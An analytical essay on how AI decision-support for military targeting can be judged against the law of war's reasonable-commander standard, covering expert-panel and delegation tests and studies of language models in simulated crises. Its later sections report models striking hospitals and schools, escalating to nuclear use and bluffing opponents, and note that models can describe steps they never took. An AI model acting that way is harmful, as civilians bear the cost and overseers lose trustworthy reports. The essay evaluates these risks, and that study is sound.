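Under the reasonable commander standard, a decision is judged on the information available at the time. States have insisted on this. When Algeria joined the Protocol, for example, it declared that "feasible" measures depend on the circumstances, information and means available at the time. But a commander can't benefit from avoiding information. The ICTY held that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, and must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets. If the staff could have found a record of the school in a one-minute database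 search, the commander can hardly plead ignorance of it.

The commander must also act in good faith. A commander who has already decided to destroy the building and then orders an analysis to justify it fails this requirement, however persuasive the analysis is. But good faith doesn't make an unreasonable belief reasonable. At an expert meeting on proportionality in 2016, participants disagreed about the exact test, but every test they suggested required the decision to be reasonable, honest or both.

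The reasonable commander standard allows a range of answers. One reasonable commander may strike while another waits for more evidence, and the law may accept both. A court therefore asks whether a reasonable commander could have made the decision, which is an easier test to meet than whether most would have. This suits a judgement that involves values, but it makes software hard to test against the standard, because there may be no single right answer to compare with the output.

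A decision can also be unreasonable without being a crime. The ICTY required intention or recklessness for the crime of unlawful attack, so simple negligence was not enough. An acquittal, like Rendulic's, is therefore weak evidence that a commander did everything the targeting rules required.

### Why the law sets no percentage

The Protocol does not specify a probability above which forces may attack. Red Cross guidance from 2009 explains that the strict standard of doubt in criminal trials can't apply to targeting, where the certainty required is what someone "can reasonably" achieve in the circumstances. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) quotes this guidance. (IHL is international humanitarian law, another name for the law of war.) Voss, a US Air Force Reserve intelligence officer, writes that in practice decision-makers consider the available intelligence,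 the urgency and the harm that a mistake could do to civilians or their own forces.

Some simple arithmetic shows why one figure would suit some cases badly. Suppose that bombing a school by mistake is nine times as bad as destroying a command post is good. If p is the probability of a command post, an attack does more good than harm on average only if:

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 9

This means p must be above 90 per cent, or above 99 per cent if the mistake is 99 times as bad. If the officers inside are directing shells at a crowded town, stopping them is worth more and the threshold falls. The law doesn't adopt this formula, and there are no agreed values to put into it. But any fixed percentage would imply some such values, whether or not they were stated.

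A percentage would also have to be calibrated. A legal threshold of 90 per cent would not distinguish a calibrated system from an overconfident one, and would give developers a reason to build the overconfident one.

Scholars have suggested more flexible approaches. In a 2012 article, Geoffrey Corn looked to US constitutional law on police searches, which requires more information for an arrest than for a brief stop. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued in 2019 that the certainty an attacker needs should depend on the context, including the value of the target and the danger to civilians. This reflects how commanders think, but it is risky because it would require less certainty for valuable targets. Those are the targets a staff most wants to find, so its members may be especially quick to accept weak evidence for them.

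Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the error rate of a whole targeting method rather than the certainty of one decision. The attacker would establish what share of the method's proposed targets are actually civilian, then ask whether that rate is lawful and whether any feasible measure could lower it. An extremely high rate that human reviewers don't correct could make the attacks indiscriminate, which Article 51 prohibits. Evaluators can measure an error rate before anyone uses the system if they have enough cases with known answers, which they can't do with a commander's state of mind.

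### The dispute over AI advice

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) accepts that AI decision-support systems can improve awareness of the battlefield and sometimes help protect civilians, but she is concerned that they turn legal and ethical judgements into numbers. Proportionality requires someone to decide how much civilian harm a military gain can justify in a particular place. If a system supplies a casualty estimate, a target score and a recommended strike, the commander may check whether the figures are within the permitted limits instead of making that decision.

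The problem is older than AI. US forces used to set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher-level approval. This value could easily influence what seemed acceptable, even though it wasn't a legal limit. With a cut-off of ten, a strike expected to kill nine civilians may look routine before anyone has asked what it would achieve. Dorsey fears that AI will strengthen the habit of relying on such numbers by producing more of them faster.

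Taylor Woodcock, a legal scholar whose work Dorsey cites, focuses on how a system presents choices. A screen that ranks three strike options and leaves out "wait until morning" influences the decision even if every figure on it is correct. Woodcock also warns against using software to remove the points where people stop to think. She acknowledges that unaided human judgement is biased too, but argues that these systems add new biases and change how people reach decisions.

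The opposing argument starts from the same legal standard. If the law judges commanders on the information available, better information should lead to more reasonable decisions. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski argued in 2022 for using AI to reduce civilian harm, and Meerveld and colleagues titled a 2023 article *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*. The duty to use available technical means to identify targets gives this view some legal support.

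Wolf treats the choice between a human method and an AI-assisted one as a precaution. If the human method wrongly labels fewer civilians as targets, the attacker may have to use it even though it is slower. But AI is not inherently more prone to such errors. If the AI-assisted method makes fewer of them and takes few resources to use, the attacker could, by the same reasoning, have to use it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because much of Dorsey's argument is about proportionality and much of Wolf's is about identification. Identifying the walled building as a command post is a question of fact, and a calibrated probability can be a good answer to it. Proportionality requires judging how many civilian deaths the building's destruction would justify, which is a question of value that no test data could settle.

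The two questions are harder to keep separate in practice, because the estimate of expected deaths appears on the same screen as the recommendation, and staff under time pressure may treat them as a single result. Wolf's approach also combines numbers with value judgements. He considers a precaution feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, so somebody has to decide how many minutes of delay to accept for one fewer mistaken target.

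### The walled building at 85 per cent

Suppose the system reports an 85 per cent probability that the walled building is a command post. Dorsey's warning applies most clearly to what this figure leaves out: the family living against the back wall, how much the officers inside control, and whether they could carry on from another building the next day. A commander who strikes because 85 per cent is above some internal limit has not assessed proportionality.

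The figure could make the decision more reasonable on the question of identity. If calibrated, it shows the remaining doubt, which an analyst might have hidden by writing "we assess that this is a command post". A 15 per cent doubt is enough to justify looking further when the alternative is a school.

The commander also needs to know how the system reached the figure. If the system counted the informant's claim twice because an allied service had repeated it, removing the duplicate, which had a likelihood ratio of 6, lowers the probability from 85 to about 49 per cent. A commander who was told of the shared source and still relied on 85 per cent would not be making reasonable use of the information.

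Even if the figure is sound, it matters whether anyone can check it. Suppose a drone can watch the gate the next morning, and has an 80 per cent chance of seeing children arrive if the building is a school and a 5 per cent chance if it is a command post. Seeing children would lower the probability of a command post from 85 to about 26 per cent, while seeing none would raise it to about 96 per cent. Waiting a few hours could therefore change the decision, and unless something urgent prevents it, an attack that night would be very hard to reconcile with the duty to verify.

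If officers in the building appeared to be directing an attack on a nearby town that would be over by morning, some reasonable commanders might then strike at 85 per cent, while others would still refuse because children might be present. Researchers can measure how much experts differ in such cases, but the legal standard alone isn't enough to choose between the two decisions.

The argument that it is unreasonable to ignore a reliable tool is strongest when the system reports an 85 per cent probability that the building is a school and the commander bombs it on the informant's word. Under the rules on doubt, a warning from a moderately reliable system may be enough to require another check, even though the same system's recommendation to attack may not be enough to justify a strike.

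### What the duty to verify requires

The law allows commanders to rely on reports from other people, as they always have, rather than see a target themselves. But under the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, which Voss quotes, they should ask for more information even if there is "only slight doubt", and seriously check its accuracy. The same duty applies when the report comes from software. Queguiner notes in a review of the precautions in Article 57 that they are limited to what is feasible, so the law may require less of a commander under fire than of one with a day to spare.

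Wolf argues that the duty begins well before a target appears on the screen. It covers choosing the method, choosing the features the system looks for, classifying each target and identifying the right place to hit. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, although nobody had decided that an embassy was a lawful target. The mistake came at the last of these stages, when NATO took the embassy for another building.

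The choice of features matters because a system usually can't observe what makes a building a military objective. The walled building would be one if officers were directing a battle from it, but the system sees antennas and night traffic. Wolf calls such signs proxy features. They are useful only if strongly associated with military use where the system operates, so an attacker who moves a system to a new front without checking this has skipped part of the verification.

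How much more the attacker must do depends partly on the error rate. If 20 in every 100 proposed targets are civilian, a measure that halves the errors removes ten mistaken targets in every 100. If the rate is one in 100, the same measure removes one in every 200. A delay that is clearly worthwhile in the first case may not be legally required in the second, depending on how much it hinders the military operation. Stricter thresholds also make a system miss more real targets, and Wolf reads the law as allowing commanders to take this into account.

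A human check is most useful if it adds something the system didn't have. An officer who watches the same drone video may catch an obvious mistake, but phoning someone who knows the town brings new evidence. Wolf doubts that a person could retrace, in the time available, how a complex system combined its many features. The more realistic options are a plausibility check by someone with enough time and training, and extra evidence from outside the system.

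The quality of the intelligence limits what either check can achieve. Voss explains that each kind of source has its own weaknesses. Photographs show a single moment and can't show the inside of a building. An intercepted call reveals what the speaker believes, which may be wrong. People also tend either to accept uncertain evidence fully or to reject it, so a commander may treat 85 per cent as a plain "yes".

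The words that accompany a number can also mislead. US analysts distinguish how likely something is from how confident they are in that assessment, although they sometimes mix the two. An 85 per cent likelihood with low confidence might rest on one old report. A commander who sees only "85%" on a display cannot tell whether it is a likelihood or a level of confidence. The Pentagon acknowledged in 2022 that its intelligence and operations staff used different terms for certainty.

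A careful commander can still be misled, even when several sources agree. In 2019 a US-led airstrike at Baghuz, in Syria, killed between four and 64 civilians, depending on the source. The ground commander had assurances from local allies, reports from US troops and drone video, none of which indicated civilians in the area. A later Pentagon review concluded that he had relied on partly inaccurate data through no fault of his own.

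Some gaps are more predictable because armed forces never have enough drones, satellites and analysts to answer every question. Commanders therefore set priorities, and Voss observes that these rarely include civilian objects. A system may hold hundreds of observations of the building's antennas and vehicles but none of its classrooms, because nobody was asked to look for classrooms. For a commander who relies on such a system, the duty to verify includes ordering someone to look for evidence of a school.

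## Can one test whether a machine's advice would be accepted as reasonable?

Software is difficult to test against the reasonable commander standard because the law allows a range of decisions and sets no pass mark. Most proposed tests therefore rely on people's judgement. Assessors judge decisions without knowing whether a person or software made them, experts supply answers to compare with the software's, or users choose whether to hand a decision to the software. These methods measure whether people accept a decision, which may still be wrong.

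### Hiding who made the decision

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the machine. A military version could use case files, each containing the evidence available at the time and a decision to strike, wait, refuse or ask for more information. Officers would have made half the decisions and software the other half. Assessors such as retired commanders and military lawyers would read the files without knowing which decisions came from the software.

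Being indistinguishable from an officer is a poor goal for a military adviser. If evaluators passed software whenever assessors could guess no better than chance who made each decision, software that repeated the officers' oversights would pass. Using a map entry that every officer had overlooked would make it fail, because assessors could then tell which decisions came from the software.

Asking whether a reasonable commander could have made the decision is closer to the law. The software would then pass if assessors accepted its decisions about as often as they accepted the officers'. Evaluators would have to define "about as often" in advance. Suppose assessors accept 90 per cent of 200 decisions by officers and 88 per cent of 200 by software. With so few cases, the software's true acceptance rate could be about 8 percentage points lower than the officers'. If the evaluators had agreed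 to tolerate a gap of 5 points, they could not pass the software yet. With 2,000 decisions from each side and the same percentages, the true gap would probably be no more than 4 points, and the software would pass.

The choice of cases matters as much as their number, because a high acceptance rate on obvious cases can hide failures on the hard ones.

Software often writes in a recognisable style, so evaluators would have to rewrite every decision in a standard form. If they leave out the reasons, assessors can't tell whether the decision-maker considered the school hypothesis or just guessed well. If they keep the reasons, assessors may accept a weak decision because its explanation is well written. The file also fixes the evidence in advance, so the test can't detect a system that would have left out the school record.

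### The Arkin test

A machine passes the "Arkin test" if it complies with the laws of war at least as well as a human soldier would in similar circumstances. The test is named after Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who argued in a 2009 book that armed robots might follow those laws more consistently than soldiers do.

In *Friend of Humans*, Toscano (2015), a US Navy lawyer, reports that some people treat "no worse than humans" as the legal minimum for an autonomous weapon. He wants a higher standard because he thinks the purpose of these weapons is to follow the law better than people do. Arkin also aimed for machines that would perform better than human soldiers.

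Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each attack before the weapon fires and blocks any that breaks a programmed limit, such as a ceiling on expected civilian harm. Even when an attack breaks no limit, the weapon may fire only if its orders require it to attack that target. A second program tightens the limits after a mistake and never loosens them. These checks depend on information from the rest of the system. If an image model has labelled a school a command post, the governor will check the attack as one on a command post.

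Soldiers make serious mistakes, which is the argument for using them as the benchmark. Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a person who sees accurately, reasons well, feels no harmful emotions and acts exactly as intended. Decades of psychological research show that nobody is like this, least of all in combat. Heller predicts that future autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. *Beyond the Ban* also compares these weapons with human soldiers, and observes that much of the debate is only about whether the machines can comply.

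Schieman, who criticises Arkin's argument, thinks even matching soldiers is harder than it looks. Following the law means recognising which rules apply, interpreting them and reconciling them with many other rules and cases. People do this without noticing how difficult it is. Schieman accepts that engineers may one day solve the problem, but thinks they have further to go than many people suppose.

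One of Toscano's own examples shows a different weakness in the benchmark. In 2004 a US Marine corporal entered a mosque in Fallujah, Iraq, and found a wounded insurgent on the floor with one arm hidden behind his head. The corporal shouted that the man was faking death and shot him. An insurgent pretending to be badly hurt had earlier shot the corporal in the face. The military cleared the corporal on the grounds of self-defence.

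The danger to the corporal's life excused his decision to fire. A robot that fired the same shot would seem to pass the test, since it would have done as well as a Marine whom the military had cleared, but it would have had no life to lose and could have waited for the man to move. Toscano suggests that designers could program such weapons not to fire unless someone fires at them. A decision that is reasonable for a frightened soldier may therefore be unreasonable for a machine, or for a staff officer using software far from the fighting.

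The Arkin test was meant for weapons, but evaluators could use it for advice by comparing officers who have the software with officers who don't. If officers working alone wrongly strike a civilian building in one hard case out of 100, officers with the software would have to handle about 300 similar cases without making that error before evaluators could be 95 per cent sure that they do better. If the error rate for officers working alone is one in 1,000, the test would take about 3,000 error-free cases.

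Software could also avoid every wrongful strike by always advising against an attack. Holding fire, which Toscano presents as a safe response to uncertainty, leaves people in danger if the command post is shelling their town. A fair comparison therefore has to count missed command posts as well as wrongful strikes.

### Agreement with a panel of experts

When a case has no known answer, evaluators can compare the software's answer with the judgements of a panel of experts. The experts read the case and state the largest number of expected civilian deaths they would accept for a given military gain. The software passes if its answer is close enough to theirs.

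Toscano hoped in 2015 that lawyers, officers, roboticists and humanitarian experts could agree on objective criteria for proportionality and program them into weapons. Later research makes this look difficult. In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested whether experts apply proportionality reliably, by checking whether they agree with each other, respond to relevant facts and resist bias.

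The study reported in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who specialised in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 US citizens. All of them read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate.

The academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract, and their answers responded to the relevant facts, unlike those of the ordinary citizens. But Statman and colleagues found too little agreement within either group of experts on specific cases. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers did, and the Israel Democracy Institute reports a divide between American and non-American academics too. Survey answers don't show what the officers would do in war, and two scenarios are too few to show how often experts disagree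 across the range of targeting decisions.

A hypothetical panel shows how such disagreement affects a pass mark. Ten experts consider a strike on a command post. Their upper limits on expected civilian deaths are 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 40 and 100.

| Rule for accepting a strike | Largest expected number of deaths |
|---|---|
| All ten experts must accept it | 0 |
| At least six must accept it | 5 |
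| It must not exceed the experts' average | 19 |
| At least one must accept it | 100 |

The evaluators' choice of rule therefore matters more than any expert's judgement. The choice of experts also matters. Replacing the expert who would accept 100 deaths with one who would accept 20 would lower the average from 19.6 to 11.6.

The legal standard does not determine which rule to use, even though its focus on what a reasonable commander *could* decide might seem to favour the last rule in the table. An expert who accepts 100 deaths may be unreasonable, and the panel has no independent way to find out.

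Evaluators could instead measure how often the software agrees with each expert. Four of the ten experts would accept a strike expected to kill 12 civilians, and six would refuse it. Two of these experts picked at random agree only 47 per cent of the time. Software that refuses the strike agrees with 60 per cent of the panel, so it appears to do better than the experts themselves. It scores higher because it sides with the majority, which doesn't mean that it has weighed the lives at stake any better.

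Part of the disagreement seems to come from politics. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon studied how 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the proportionality of targeted killings, in which a state kills a particular suspected terrorist. They ran the experiment slightly more than a year before the 2014 war in Gaza. The participants responded to relevant facts, but their ideological preferences also had a strong effect. The researchers found no sign that participants processed the facts in a biased way. It seems that people can understand a case equally well and still reach different conclusions because they value different things.

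More recent experiments asked Israelis and Americans for the highest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable. The researchers varied the countries in the scenarios, and sometimes invented them, so that the results would not depend on attitudes to one real enemy. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) reports that ideology affected the answers. An armed force that chose its own panel could therefore make the test easier or harder to pass without changing its wording.

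*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical response to the 2020 study, questions whether experts who disagree so widely can give commanders practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. This approach may help in training officers, but it is hard to turn into a test of software, because software can write about the value of civilian lives without caring about them.

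Because experts can't agree on a number, Amichai Cohen, a law expert at the Israel Democracy Institute, would focus on the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards. Evaluators could check whether a system estimated the civilian harm, looked for a less harmful option and reported its uncertainty. They would also have to check that the system had done this work, since a language model can produce a convincing account of steps it never took.

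A panel is also more useful for cases on which nearly all experts agree, so evaluators could test software on only those. Software should fail, for example, if it approves destroying an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry. Evaluators could also change one fact at a time. If the expected number of deaths doubles and nothing else changes, the software should not become more likely to approve the strike. These tests can reveal clearly unreasonable advice, but they cannot settle the cases that divide experts.

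### In the Moment: matching a particular person

DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, deals with disagreement by measuring how a particular person makes difficult choices, rather than by looking for one right answer. It adjusts software to choose in the same way as that person, then tests whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to it.

The research so far concerns medical triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first when they can't treat everyone at once. It has not tested decisions to attack. The programme also goes beyond decision support, because it aims for software that makes decisions without a person checking each one.

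The idea came from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about the exact edge of an organ or tumour. Evaluators therefore compare an algorithm's outline with the spread of outlines experts have drawn, according to DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). If the algorithm's outline falls within that spread over many trials, they consider it comparable to human work.

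To apply this to decisions, researchers first need to describe how a person decides. They ask "probes", which are mostly questions with a few possible answers. For example, a probe might describe two casualties with similar injuries, only one of whom belongs to the medic's own unit. A single answer reveals little, but if later probes make the other casualty's injuries steadily worse, the point at which the medic switches to choosing that casualty shows how strongly he or she favours the unit.

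DARPA's call for research proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), limited probes to a few hundred across all the scenarios in a field. It also required the scenarios to recreate the mental pressure of real decisions, for instance with a time limit.

The answers place each person on several scales, such as willingness to take risks. The software answers the same probes and is placed on the same scales. The alignment score measures how close the two positions are, usually from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (full alignment). DARPA left the exact formula to the research teams. In a simple version, a medic might score 0.8 for protecting his own safety and 0.3 for favouring his own unit, while the software scores 0.7 and 0.5. The gaps of 0.1 and 0.2 average 0.15, so the alignment score is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

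Scoring the software against a group is harder. If half the medics score 0.1 on a scale and the other half score 0.9, software that scores the average, 0.5, resembles none of them. DARPA therefore asked for a score based on where the experts cluster, and required the teams to explain how they would handle more than one cluster. It expected the group to have perhaps three to five trusted experts.

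Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes one contractor's software, in which a language model rates each option on each scale and ordinary arithmetic picks the option closest to the target. Suppose the target for favouring one's own unit is 0.3. If treating the soldier from the unit first is rated 0.9 and treating the stranger first is rated 0.1, the software chooses the stranger, because 0.1 is closer to 0.3. An operator can change the target without retraining the language model.

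To test delegation, evaluators show triage professionals the choices of two algorithms and a human medic, without revealing which is which. One algorithm has been aligned to the trusted experts or to a particular person, while the baseline algorithm has no information about those people's attributes. The professionals say whom they would trust with the decision. DARPA's goal for the first phase was for them to prefer the aligned algorithm to the baseline 60 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. The goal for the second phase was 85 per cent, although another passage in the same document gives 80.

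### What the medics chose

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* reports a study by the programme's evaluation team (McVay, de Visser and colleagues). The team recruited 75 people, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, and analysed data from 64.

The researchers measured four attributes: how much a medic considers whether patients are to blame for the situation, favours patients from the medic's own unit, protects his or her own safety, and looks for more casualties instead of staying with current ones. They then showed each participant choices made by software aligned with that person, misaligned software and a baseline version.

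When participants had to choose between the aligned software and the baseline, they picked the aligned software 85 per cent of the time, which matches the goal for the second phase. This is good evidence that these medics preferred software that shared their priorities, though the 256 choices analysed came from only 64 people and so were not fully independent.

The alignment score's link with trust was much weaker. Its correlation with participants' trust ratings was 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several attributes together. These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. This may be because some people rate everything highly and others rate nothing highly, which matters less when each person chooses between two systems. DARPA hoped the alignment score could stand in for trust, but the correlation is too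 weak to support using it that way for an individual user.

McVay and colleagues also report that the attribute measurements predicted what participants did in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise, including whom they treated first and whom they evacuated. They don't give the size of these effects. The results come from the team that evaluated the programme for DARPA, and independent researchers have not yet shown that the same approach works outside triage. Kitware began extending its software to cyber security in 2025.

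Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran related trials in October 2025 at Colchester and Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* explains that researchers measured participants' priorities at a desktop and in virtual reality, then showed them choices made by an AI that was either aligned or misaligned with those priorities. The participants decided whether they would delegate to this "medic", and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. The scenarios covered blame and military affiliation, as in the American study, and added patients' life expectancy and quality of life. When Dstl described the trials in March 2026, it had not finished its analysis and gave no results.

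### Acceptable and correct

All these tests except the Arkin test treat acceptance as evidence of a good decision. This assumption is plausible when assessors know the subject and have the relevant facts. It fails when they accept a decision for reasons other than its quality.

Fluent writing can influence whether assessors accept a recommendation. Evaluators can measure this effect by giving one group a recommendation with a short, plain explanation and another group the same recommendation with a polished page that adds no facts. If 60 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second accept it, the writing accounts for the 20-point difference. Evaluators can also attach the polished page to a recommendation that contradicts the evidence and count how many assessors notice.

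Shared bias is harder to detect because assessors and software make the same mistake. In the Moment shows how this could happen by design. If a medic favours casualties from his own unit, software has to favour them too to get a high alignment score, and the medic may trust it more as a result. But the First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so a high score would mean the software had copied a preference the law forbids. A commander who cares little about civilian deaths could likewise be given software with the same priorities and find its advice entirely reasonable.

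Adding assessors helps only if they don't all miss the same flaws. Suppose each of nine assessors has a 70 per cent chance of spotting a flaw in a recommendation. If their judgements are independent, a majority will spot it about 90 per cent of the time. If they all miss the same flaws because they had the same training, the figure stays at 70 per cent.

Even ideal assessors would accept some decisions that turn out to be wrong. Suppose a calibrated system gives each of 100 buildings an 85 per cent chance of being a command post, and the danger in each case is urgent enough that a reasonable commander could strike. Assessors could properly accept all 100 strikes, although about 15 would hit something else. If engineers improved the system to support 100 strikes at 95 per cent, only about five would. The acceptance rate would stay at 100 per cent, so the test would not detect an improvement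 that spared about ten buildings.

Evaluators need to measure whether advice is accepted as reasonable separately from whether it is accurate, because a commander who bombed a real command post on a rumour would score well if only correct results counted.

Organisers can also test whether acceptance predicts accuracy by running exercises in which they know what each building is but the assessors don't. Suppose assessors accept 160 of 200 recommendations and reject 40. If 136 of the accepted recommendations and 34 of the rejected ones correctly identify the building, both groups are 85 per cent accurate, and the assessors' approval would not help show whether the software had identified a building correctly. If 95 per cent of the accepted recommendations and 45 per cent of the rejected ones were correct, their approval would be useful evidence.

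This method can't test judgements of proportionality, which have no correct answer for the organisers to hide. Expert acceptance may be the best evidence available for these judgements, but evaluators should report how much the experts disagreed and who chose them.

### Should software face a stricter standard than commanders?

Supporters of these tests can reply that the law judges human commanders in the same way. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, explains that commanders have wide discretion in proportionality decisions. On this view, it would be unfair to reject software for mistakes the law would excuse in a person.

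The reply is right that nobody should demand perfect results from software, but it is less convincing as an argument for approving a system on acceptance alone. A court examines a decision already made and can question the person who made it about what they knew and intended, but a test before deployment has to support thousands of future decisions in situations the assessors haven't seen. A hidden fault in a system may also lead every headquarters using it to make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human commanders are more likely to make different ones.

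Accuracy also matters under the legal standard, because test results are part of the information available to a commander. Suppose exercises have shown that a system labels one school in five as a command post. A commander who knows this and orders a strike based only on the system's label can't defend the decision by saying that a panel found the advice reasonable.

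## How do language models decide in simulated military crises?

Language models that command forces in simulated crises readily threaten escalation and seldom make concessions. Some choose targets that the law of war protects. These choices depend on the model, the wording of the instructions and the available options. A model may also answer the same question differently when asked again.

### The first experiments

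In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of invented nations. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. According to the literature review in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025), the models' strategies generally resembled the experts', but the models favoured aggressive moves, such as pre-emptive strikes, more than the experts did. When a model simulated a discussion among several players, the players agreed with little real debate. Shrivastava and colleagues found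 that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running the same prompt again, changed models' decisions.

Developers have since replaced these models. Later studies used both newer models and different games, so they can't show whether models have become more or less aggressive. But they test things the early studies left out, such as whether a model picks unlawful targets and how it behaves under a deadline.

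### Strikes on civilian and dual-use targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera's method to measure legal risk. The scenario is an air war that begins when a country called Oceana launches a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland. Four other countries must decide how to respond: a distant power with ties to Eastland, two wary neighbours and a mediator. One language model plays all six countries, each with its own written profile. On each of 14 turns, every country chooses up to three actions, and a "world model" summarises the events for the next turn.

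The countries choose from 30 actions. Half are measures such as waiting, opening peace talks or imposing sanctions, and the other half are strikes. Five strikes hit military targets. Five hit dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces: a bridge, a telecoms hub, a power facility, a port and a railway station. The last five hit a refugee camp, a school, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. (One table lists a commercial airport instead of the school, but the full catalogue of actions has the school.)

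Drinkall counted every strike on a civilian target as an apparent breach of the rule of distinction. He counted strikes on dual-use targets separately, because they can be lawful if the attacker has weighed the civilian harm. Each model played 30 games, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with at least one civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
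| Civilian strikes per game | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Dual-use strikes per game | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Chance of a civilian strike per turn, turns 1–4 | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Turns 5–9 | 15% | 13% | 5% |
| Turns 10–14 | 47% | 16% | 13% |

The gap between Llama and Gemini in civilian strikes is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o's average did not differ significantly from either model's, although fewer of its games than Llama's included any civilian strike. The models differed little in how often they hit dual-use targets, and civilian strikes did not differ significantly by region.

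Six countries can each take three actions a turn for 14 turns, or 252 actions in a game. A program that picked at random would make about 42 civilian strikes, so all three models clearly avoided them most of the time. But that isn't good enough for a military adviser, because deliberately bombing a hospital even once is unacceptable. The civilian strikes also came in clusters, and games that had any usually had about five.

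Drinkall also estimated how much harm the models would accept. He gave each civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of deaths, based on three of the deadliest recent attacks on places of that kind. A bridge counts as 5 deaths, a hospital as 210 and a residential city as 221. The average estimate per strike rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These figures are useful for comparing models, but they don't predict casualties, since they leave out the time of day, any warning and the number of people nearby.

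The simulation's design may partly explain the rise over time. One model plays every country, so an aggressive model faces equally aggressive opponents, and each attack gives the others a reason to retaliate. A game with a more restrained opponent might have gone differently.

The game also leaves out the problem of identifying a target. The catalogue describes the strike on the refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm", so a model that chose it already had information about the target and the harm. A model could avoid all such strikes in the game and still recommend bombing the walled building because it had failed to identify it as a school. Drinkall acknowledges that he did not simulate uncertain information and that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression.

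### Planning against officers

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* compares three language models with six officers (two second lieutenants, two captains and two colonels). The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and an OpenAI model identified as o1 in one passage and o3 in the results. Each model and officer analysed ten battle scenarios without names, dates or places. They assessed each side's forces, proposed opening moves, adapted to new events and explained the outcome.

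The paper lists decision soundness among the qualities it evaluates, but gives no separate score for it. Instead, the researchers wrote 30 facts about each battle and checked how many appeared in each answer. Precision is the share of an answer's scored claims that were correct, and recall is the share of the 30 facts that it included. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

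In the first battle, the output of OpenAI's model included 26 of the facts and three false claims. Its precision was 90 per cent and its recall 87 per cent, giving an F1 score of 0.88.

Across all ten battles, the best captain averaged 0.893, the colonels 0.879, Claude 0.874, OpenAI's model 0.865, the second lieutenants 0.848 and DeepSeek 0.806. Experts also rated the reasoning, using words such as "strong" and "moderate". They rated Claude above the officers at tracing consequences through several steps, but the officers above the models at judging terrain. Claude took about a minute per scenario, compared with about an hour for the colonels and more than two and a half hours for the second lieutenants.

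The F1 score measures how closely an answer matched the known course of a battle, not whether its plan was sound, so an officer who found a better plan than the historical commander's would get no extra credit. Some of the battles also never took place. The scenarios came from a website for miniature wargames and include a clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Germany in 1977, so the "historically verified facts" about that battle must have come from a game designer.

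The choice of answers also favoured the models, because the researchers ran each model five times per scenario and analysed only the fifth run, which they found more coherent and complete. They did no significance tests. Every participant named the right winner in all ten battles, so that question was too easy to distinguish between them. The comparison is reasonable evidence that a model can quickly write an analysis containing about as many correct points as an officer's, but weak evidence that the model's plans would work.

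### Nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21. The crises included a contest over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and fears of a first strike.

Both sides move at the same time. On each turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next action. It then announces an intended action and privately chooses its real one, which allows it to bluff. The 30 options run from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaces a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that model is told about the accident.

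| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| At least tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| At least a threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

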